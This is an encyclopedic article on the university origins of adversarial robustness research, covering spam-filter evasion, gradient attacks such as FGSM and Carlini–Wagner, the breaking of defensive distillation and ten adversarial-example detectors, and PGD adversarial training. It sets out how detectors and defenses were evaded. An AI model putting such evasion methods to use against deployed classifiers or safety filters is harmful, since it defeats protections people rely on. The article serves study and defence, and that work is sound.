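# University origins of adversarial robustness as a safety research field

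## What is an adversarial example, and what was known before 2016?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Ordinary tests use inputs drawn by chance from roughly the same source as the system's training examples. Robustness researchers assume an opponent who searches for the worst input. A network that misreads fewer than 2% of handwritten digits in an ordinary test may misread all of them after changes that a person barely notices. The field grew out of computer security, where spam filters and malware detectors face such opponents every day. University groups, notably at Berkeley and MIT, later developed much of its methodology.

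### Basic terms

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so the input is 3,072 numbers, usually between 0 and 1. A neural network combines these numbers in layers of weighted sums and ends with one raw score, or logit, for each class. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the most probable class becomes the label.

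Training uses a measure of error called the loss. It is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one number changes. In training, the software uses backpropagation to compute a slope for each weight, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which has one slope for each pixel value. An attacker who has this gradient can leave the weights unchanged and shift the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

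An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong output. Usually the attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and changes it within a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the test allows. Measuring the change requires a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The choice of norm strongly affects which changes count as small. Adding 1/255 to all 3,072 values of a small image gives a change with an L∞ size of 0.004 and an L2 size of about 0.22, but an L0 size of 1,024 because every pixel changes. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 by all three measures.

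A claim of robustness also needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. White-box attackers know the model and its defense completely. Black-box attackers can only query the model or attack a substitute they train themselves. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field from the University of Cagliari, also describes a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the type of model and its input features but not its weights or training data. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks from complete ignorance, since even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for and, with images, that its inputs are pixels. Attacks through a substitute work because an adversarial example built against one model often makes another fail too, a property called transferability.

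### Spam filters and the first attacks

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights in a message, and blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold. Such a filter is a linear classifier, and spammers soon learned to lower the sum in two ways. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes both: misspelling "cheap" as "che4p", which removes an incriminating word, and inserting innocent words. It measures the attack by the smallest number of words the spammer must change, which is in effect a perturbation budget. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) still lists synonyms, inserted words and spaced-out spam words among the ways to deceive a filter.

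At the University of Washington, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. Each word contributes a known amount to a message's score, and the filter blocks messages that score above a threshold. Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer, whose best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, provided that the total cost is less than the value of getting the message through. Finding that set exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, but rounding the scores makes a good approximation practical. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipated these changes, and in their spam experiments it could greatly outperform an ordinary one. Their spammer knew everything about the ordinary filter and assumed that the filter was not expecting an attack.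 The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a spammer who learns of the new filter and adapts to it, a case the paper discusses only briefly.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows everything about the filter. Daniel Lowd was at the University of Washington and Christopher Meek at Microsoft Research. On his *Research* page, Lowd recalls spending a summer at Microsoft Research in 2004 working on the "good words" trick. The attacker in their paper starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, can submit any other message, and sees only the verdict. The attacker tries to find a message that passes with few changes from the one they want to send, without reconstructing the whole filter.

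Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear classifiers with continuous features, an attacker can use a manageable (polynomial) number of queries to find an evasion whose changes are as close to the smallest possible as desired. Filters that record only which words are present are harder to reconstruct. Even deciding whether a given word matters is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The attacker can still find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, if all changes count equally. Keeping the weights secret was therefore weak protection, because evading a filter can be much easier than learning it.

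These papers concerned evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model. In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, all at the University of California, Berkeley, set out a wider taxonomy of attacks. In the extended version that Biggio and Roli use, one axis separates attackers who can tamper with training data from those who can alter only test inputs. Another separates attacks that get bad inputs through (violating integrity) from those that make the system unusable (violating availability) and those that extract private information. A third separates attacks on particular cases from indiscriminate ones. Adversarial examples are test-time attacks on integrity.

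The Berkeley group also tried the other categories. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used the same filter as the running example in a journal version of the taxonomy. By 2011 the work had a name. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues at Berkeley, Tübingen, Intel and Microsoft, described an "emerging field of study".

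### Gradient attacks, from malware to images

By then researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and many expected nonlinear ones to be harder. Biggio and Roli recount evidence for this view from 2013, when Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files. The detector used a support vector machine, a classifier that in this case separated malicious files from harmless ones with a curved boundary. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive evasion strategy worked for 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this to the classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one.

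Šrndić and Laskov themselves helped to overturn the result. They were among the authors of Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper of 2013 whose open version carries the later date. The team came from the universities of Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen. If g(x) is the detector's score for a file x, with positive values meaning "malicious", their attack looks for

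minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where x₀ is the original file and d_max the budget. The algorithm computes the gradient of g, takes a small step that lowers the score, and moves back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), later the standard attack on image classifiers, has the same structure. Biggio and colleagues aimed for the lowest score within the budget rather than the smallest change that crosses the boundary, since a defender can stop a file that only just crosses by adjusting the threshold a little.

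They tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detector counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal might break the file. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine. Attackers without access to the detector did only slightly worse. They trained a substitute on 100 files that the real detector had labelled, then used the files that fooled the substitute against the real detector.

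Neural networks at first seemed much more robust in this test, but Biggio and colleagues traced the difference to how the attack searched. A network's score can be almost flat far from the decision boundary, which leaves the gradient near zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, more attacks evaded detection. Some later defenses for image classifiers also seemed more robust than they were because the gradient search failed.

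Universities had led nearly all of this earlier work, with some industrial partners. Google's involvement began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples". Three of its seven authors were at Google, three were at New York University (one of them also at Facebook), and Ian Goodfellow was at the University of Montreal. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm that made the network assign that label to x + r. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss on the wrong label.

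The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. An average distortion of about 0.0065 was enough to make AlexNet, the best-known image network of the time, label photographs of various subjects "ostrich". On handwritten digits, a change with a root-mean-square size of 0.063 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. A network's average sensitivity to noise is therefore almost no guide to its sensitivity to the worst-case change.

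The evidence for transfer was more mixed than the paper's reputation suggests. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. Examples built to fool the first network with the smallest possible change raised the second network's error to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by roughly two thirds, to a size of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Minimal examples lie just past one model's decision boundary, so they may not cross another model's, which lies elsewhere. This gives some support to Biggio and Roli's complaint that searching for the smallest change is a poor security test, though a good way to study a model's sensitivity.

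Biggio and Roli also object to dating the whole field from 2014. They have a stake in who gets credit, but the chronology back to 2004 supports them on evasion in general. They describe the gradient attacks of 2013 as parallel discoveries from different starting points. The Cagliari group wanted to defeat detectors, whereas Szegedy and colleagues were trying to interpret what networks had learned and expected to find visible changes to the objects. Their new finding was how small the changes could be on accurate deep networks. A spammer can alter a message only as far as it stays readable and persuasive. Requiring changes to a photograph to be invisible has no such practical rationale, and researchers later disputed whether real attackers would need to respect that limit.

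### The fast gradient sign method and the linearity argument

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images, as rational numbers lie among the reals. A year later, Goodfellow, by then at Google, and his colleagues there, Shlens and Szegedy, proposed a simpler explanation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), they argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

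A linear model computes a score w·x, where x is the list of inputs and w is the list of weights. Adding a change η to x changes the score by w·η. If no input may move by more than ε, the score rises most when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that η = ε·sign(w). Each input then raises the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, for a total of ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight.

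For a 32-by-32 colour image, n is 3,072. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255 (about 0.031, or eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale), the score can shift by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If a score above zero means "cat" and the image starts at 0.5, a downward shift of that size changes the label. Random changes of plus or minus ε mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute size, the typical random shift is only about 0.017, smaller by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072. A 224-by-224 image has about 150,000 inputs, so with the same average weight the worst-case shift would be about 47. That growth depends on the assumption that the weights don't shrink as the number of inputs increases.

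To apply this to a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as if it were linear near the image and replaced the weights with its gradient:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, and y is the correct label. This fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient computation, while the earlier approach needed a full optimization for each image. It finds the worst possible change within the L∞ budget for a two-class linear model and approximates it for a deep network. On handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 raised one network's error to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ε of 0.1 produced an error of 87.15%. The budget for digits is large, and is defensible only because those images are nearly black and white and people can still read them.

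The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and if networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, one change should work against many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two simpler models on examples built against a deep network. When the deep network and a linear classifier both made mistakes, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near the patterns it has learned. The gap fits their hypothesis, though they acknowledged that the hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

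A later test counted against the literal version of the linear explanation. Many modern networks are linear only in patches, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) mapped the patches along the path from an image to its FGSM counterpart. The two ends lay in different patches, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That conclusion holds for exact linearity around an image, but counting patches does not show how sharply the slopes change between them. A rougher version of the explanation, in which many small effects add up in one direction, could still be true.

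Results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, show FGSM's limits. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made the attack little more effective, as one would expect if the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide to the loss further away.

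FGSM was fast enough that Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training as a defense. They trained a digit-recognition network on these examples together with the clean images, an early form of adversarial training. The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although it still assigned high confidence to its mistakes. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it did not show how the network would perform against a stronger one.

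## How did the Berkeley attacks defeat defensive distillation?

Defensive distillation, a way of training neural networks, seemed for some months to stop nearly all adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues at Penn State, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the US Army Research Laboratory described it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They reported that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45% with almost no loss of accuracy. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, at Berkeley, showed that networks trained this way still had adversarial examples. The earlier attack had missed them largely because of a numerical problem.

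### How defensive distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size. It relies on the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, with an added constant T called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit for class i. Ordinary networks use T = 1, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. Suppose an image has a logit of 10 for "7" and 0 for "1", and ignore the other digits. At T = 1 the probability of "1" is about 0.00005. At T = 100 it is about 0.475.

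The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run this network on the training images, still at T = 100, and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images and the soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

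Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to discourage overconfidence and make the network's output change more smoothly around each image. They calculated that a higher temperature shrinks the slope of every probability with respect to every pixel if the logits stay fixed. But the logits change during training, and the finished network runs at T = 1. The team thought intuitively that resetting the temperature would do no harm because the weights stay the same, but they acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

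They tested the defense with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an L0 attack that Papernot had developed with other colleagues. It uses gradients to find the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong label, changes them greatly, and repeats until the label changes or it has altered 112 input values. They tried all nine wrong labels for each of 100 images. At T = 100, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.89% to 5.11%, and it fell further on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

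Papernot and colleagues also found that the average gradient of the distilled network was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother model. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so gradients this small could equally be a sign of numerical failure. They argued that the method would not start an arms race because they saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of it, but warned that attacks they had not tried might still work.

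### Why the older attacks failed

During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

When the temperature returns to 1, the network no longer divides the logits, but they remain large. The gap of 10 in the example becomes 1,000, and the probability of "1" becomes e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit gap, so it also rounds to zero. The slope of the loss on the correct label is proportional to one minus that label's probability, so it rounds to zero too. An attack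 that follows these slopes has no direction to move in, even if a small change to the image would change the label.

Carlini and Wagner fixed this in their short paper by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient. They also simplified how JSMA ranks pixels. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing an average of 36.4 pixels, or 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels. They noted that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

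JSMA as originally published used the logits and so avoided the vanishing gradients, but it failed because it gives equal weight to changes in every logit. If a pixel helps the target class but also raises another class's logit from −100 to −80, the algorithm may reject that pixel, even though the other class's probability is still practically zero. Distillation makes all the logits larger, which also enlarges these irrelevant changes.

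Papernot and McDaniel published new results in defense of distillation the same month, but these did not answer the Berkeley attack, because they neither mentioned nor tested the modified JSMA. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), they tested the fast gradient sign method on digits with a budget of 0.3. Its success rate fell from 88.03% on the ordinary network to below 1.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner later found that dividing the logits by T did not make the method succeed, and they could not explain why. Still, the failure of a one-step attack is weak evidence of what an iterative attack can do.

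Papernot and other colleagues also defeated their own defense. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), they fooled a distilled network with adversarial examples built against a substitute model. They called the underlying weakness gradient masking, and later researchers called one kind of it obfuscated gradients. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that a defense can be attacked through a substitute if it hides gradients but leaves the model's errors in place. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) added confirmation with an attack that uses no gradients, only the label the network returns.

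### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The short paper repaired one attack for use against one defense. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner set out to build attacks strong enough to test defenses in general. Given an image x and a chosen wrong label t, they wanted the smallest change δ that makes the network assign t to x + δ while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. A label changes abruptly, which makes the requirement hard to handle with gradients. They therefore replaced it with a smoother penalty f and solved

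minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The inner difference measures how far the target class trails the strongest other class. If "cat" has the highest logit at 12 and the target "ship" has 5, the penalty is 7, and it reaches zero when "ship" matches the highest other logit. The constant κ is a confidence margin. With κ = 0 the penalty stops falling at that point, but with κ = 20 it keeps falling until "ship" leads by 20.

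To keep the pixels valid, they wrote each one as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and let the optimizer adjust wᵢ. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of wᵢ gives a legal pixel: 0 gives 0.5, and 3 gives about 0.998. The simpler method of clipping pixels back into range after each step can disrupt optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Building the clipping into the penalty avoids that problem, but a pixel pushed well past its limit can get stuck where the slope is zero.

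The constant c balances changing the label against keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the optimizer barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If c is too large, the optimizer changes the image more than it needs to. The attack uses a binary search to find a small c that still changes the label. It then rounds the pixels to the 256 brightness levels of a real image and adjusts the example if rounding has undone the label change.

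A single value of c works only if the penalty's slope stays fairly steady during the search, which is a second reason to use logits. With one probability-based penalty, the average slope was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search was hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on ordinary MNIST networks. When the target was the hardest wrong label for each image, attacks using three of the probability-based penalties succeeded only 17% to 24% of the time, while attacks using either logit-based penalty always succeeded. Attacks using cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work mostly used, also always succeeded but needed changes nearly 30% larger than the best penalty required.

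The L0 and L∞ norms required different procedures. The L0 norm counts changed pixels, which gives no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, restores and freezes it, and repeats until it can't find an adversarial example. With the L∞ norm, the gradient acts only on the largest change, and the optimizer tends to swing back and forth between two pixels. The L∞ attack therefore penalizes every change above a threshold, lowering the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fall below it.

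### What the attacks showed about distillation

All three attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation at T = 100. The table gives the average size of the change to the image when Carlini and Wagner chose the wrong label at random.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
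| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The 100% success rate should be read alongside these distances, because Carlini and Wagner counted any success, however large the change. Papernot's 0.45% came from a test that allowed at most 112 changed values. On distilled MNIST networks, the new L0 attack changed only 19 pixels on average, and 36 for the hardest wrong label, so the looser rule does not explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distance nearly doubled, which is more than the slight effect the paper describes. Yet a distance of 0.60, spread evenly, changes each value by less than three brightness steps.

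The temperature experiment shows most clearly what had gone wrong in the original test. As the temperature rose from 1 to 5 to 100, JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% to 24% to about 0.5%. But the average distance found by the new L2 attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the old attack worse at finding errors without moving the errors further away. A successful attack puts an upper limit on a network's robustness, but a failed one doesn't set a lower limit, because a better search may succeed. A low success rate for existing attacks is therefore weak evidence for a defense, particularly if nobody has worked out why the attacks fail.

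Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using its gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, though less reliably when they only just fool the first. Raising the margin κ produces examples that an ordinary network misclassifies with higher confidence, which should transfer better. Between two ordinary networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, transfer approached 100% at a margin of about 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% at a margin of 40, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers of new defenses run this transfer test as well as a strong direct attack.

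### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

Many researchers had meanwhile given up trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers, using three levels of attacker knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier.
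- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method but lacks the trained detector and its exact training data, and has to rely on transfer from a substitute.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters.

Six of the ten detectors looked much weaker when tested with the Carlini–Wagner attack instead of older ones, even though the attacker took no account of the detector. One of them, by Metzen and colleagues, reads the inner layers of the classifier. It caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, but against the newer attack it caught 81% while also flagging 28% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because their code wasn't public, and they found this one very hard to train, so part of the decline may reflect their copy rather than the original design.

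For the perfect-knowledge attack on detectors of this kind, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", which gets the highest score exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An attack that makes the merged function choose any ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. Grosse and colleagues' detector had caught 98.5% of Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it, but it failed every time against an attacker with perfect knowledge. The average L2 change rose by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. A limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98% of the time. None of the ten detectors withstood a perfect-knowledge attack. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped appreciably only on simple data.

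Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on MNIST because of a quirk of the dataset. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a combination of patterns ranked by how much they vary across the data. Adversarial digits contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit, where the pixels in clean images are almost always exactly zero and the attacks had left faint marks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

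The most resistant detector came from Feinman and colleagues. It runs an image through the network many times, randomly switching off some units on each run, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. It caught 95% of ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 and still caught 60% from the first attack designed specifically against it. Carlini and Wagner found that their merged function was again using probabilities, so no value of c worked well. They then averaged the logit penalty over several fixed versions of the randomized network and succeeded 98% of the time, which showed that the first tailored attack had made the detector look much stronger than it was. The average change on CIFAR-10 was about five times larger than without the detector, though still invisible, and they considered the detector the only defense of the ten that was "not completely broken".

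### Combining weak defenses

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), a Berkeley paper co-written by Carlini, tested whether several weak detectors could be strong together. If each of three detectors missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were independent, only one attack in a thousand would pass all three. The researchers distinguished a static attacker, who uses existing methods and doesn't know about the defense, from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack around it.

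Their first case was feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi. This method makes one copy of the image with fewer colour levels and another with neighbouring pixels smoothed, then raises an alarm if the network's probabilities differ too much between versions. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against static attacks. The adaptive attack by He and colleagues evaded it on every MNIST image, with an average L2 change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 1.38 with no defense. They called 4.76 very small, but Carlini and Wagner had written in the ten-detector study that people begin to notice changes to digits at 3.81. The CIFAR-10 result is more persuasive because the attack again succeeded on every image, with an average change of only 0.60.

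The second case combined a general classifier with specialists trained on different subsets of the classes, and treated disagreement among them as a warning. The adaptive attack made all of them agree on the wrong digit for every image, but the changes to the images had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool an ordinary network.

He and colleagues combined three detectors that were not designed to work together: Metzen's, one by Gong and colleagues, and a second method from Feinman's group. An image had to pass all three. On CIFAR-10 this raised the average change from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. Shared weaknesses partly explain why the combination helped so little. Examples built against Gong's detector alone also fooled Feinman's 96% of the time, though those built against Feinman's fooled Gong's only 21% of the time. Where the weaknesses did not overlap, the attacker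 could still optimize against all three detectors at once.

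## What did adversarial training at MIT achieve?

Adversarial training at MIT produced image classifiers whose measured robustness fell only slightly during several years of outside attacks. The Berkeley attacks had shown that a defense could easily look strong in its designers' own tests. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) specified which changes a network should withstand, then trained networks against the strongest attack they could run within those limits. Under the hardest attacks they tried, their digit classifier labelled 89.3% of test images correctly, and their classifier for small colour photographs labelled 45.8% correctly.

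### The min-max formulation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over images x and their labels y. The MIT group looked for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has altered each image:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

L is the loss, E is the average over images and labels, and S is the set of allowed changes. In these experiments, S contained every change δ with an L∞ size of at most ε. The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed change that raises the loss most on one image. The outer minimization is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

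The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. If the highest loss anywhere in S is below 0.69, the correct label always has more than half the probability, so no attack within the budget can change the network's answer for that image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network.

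Mądry and colleagues traced the formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about minimizing the maximum risk in 1945, and to decades of work on robust optimization. Two groups, Ruitong Huang's and Uri Shaham's, had separately applied versions of it to neural networks in 2015. Both replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which reduces the attack to a single step. Shaham's group tested its networks only with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. The MIT group pointed out that an attacker who can shift each pixel by just over 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so the 70% reflected a weak attack.

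### How one training step works

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Unlike FGSM, PGD takes many small steps and computes a new gradient each time. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already used a multi-step version of FGSM on images.

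For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the budget was 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, and training used seven steps of size 2. A pixel with value 100 could therefore take any value from 92 to 108. If the attack started it at 97 and the gradient stayed positive, the pixel would move to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would take it to 109, and the projection would return it to 108.

One training step then goes as follows:

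1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Shift each pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

With seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The attacks must also start over after each update because the weights have changed.

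Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, even though the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimization, gives a reason for this. If one change is worse than all others, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that change. A tiny adjustment to the weights may shift the worst change, but that shift has almost no further effect on the loss.

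The theorem's assumptions hold only approximately here. It requires a smooth loss and the true maximum, but common network components put kinks in the loss, and PGD may find only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues replied that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still helps against attacks in that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states more bluntly that the theorem "does not strictly apply", although the training seems to work.

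The MIT group also misapplied the theorem. They concluded that any worst-case change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gave a counterexample. The conclusion can fail when several changes are equally bad. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both currently zero, and two changes to an image give losses of 1 + u + v and 1 − 2u + v. Both losses are 1. An update based only on the first change lowers u and v by the same amount, say 0.1. The first loss falls to 0.8, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering v alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

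Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples into one direction, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster early in training for some networks with smooth components. PGD training, the MIT method, still worked better for networks with more common components, and Latorre and colleagues said current theory could not explain why. The case for PGD training is therefore mainly experimental.

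In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) pointed out another gap between the loss that training minimizes and the classification errors that matter. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.3 to the correct label for one altered image and divides the rest evenly among nine wrong labels. The loss is 1.2, but the network still classifies the image correctly. For another altered image, it assigns 0.45 to the correct label and 0.5 to a wrong one, so it makes an error even though the loss is only 0.8. An attack that maximizes the loss would select the first image and miss the error.

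### Was PGD the strongest possible attack?

Training against PGD protects a network against other attacks only if those attacks can't find much worse changes than PGD does. Mądry and colleagues investigated this with five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off.

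For each image, the final losses of the PGD runs were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The runs reached distinct local maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them.

The MIT group conjectured from this that a first-order attacker, one who uses only gradients of the loss, would not find significantly better maxima than PGD. They compared this to cryptography, where a system need only resist opponents with limited computing power. They argued that a network that resisted PGD would resist all current attacks, because first-order methods were by far the most common way to optimize neural networks.

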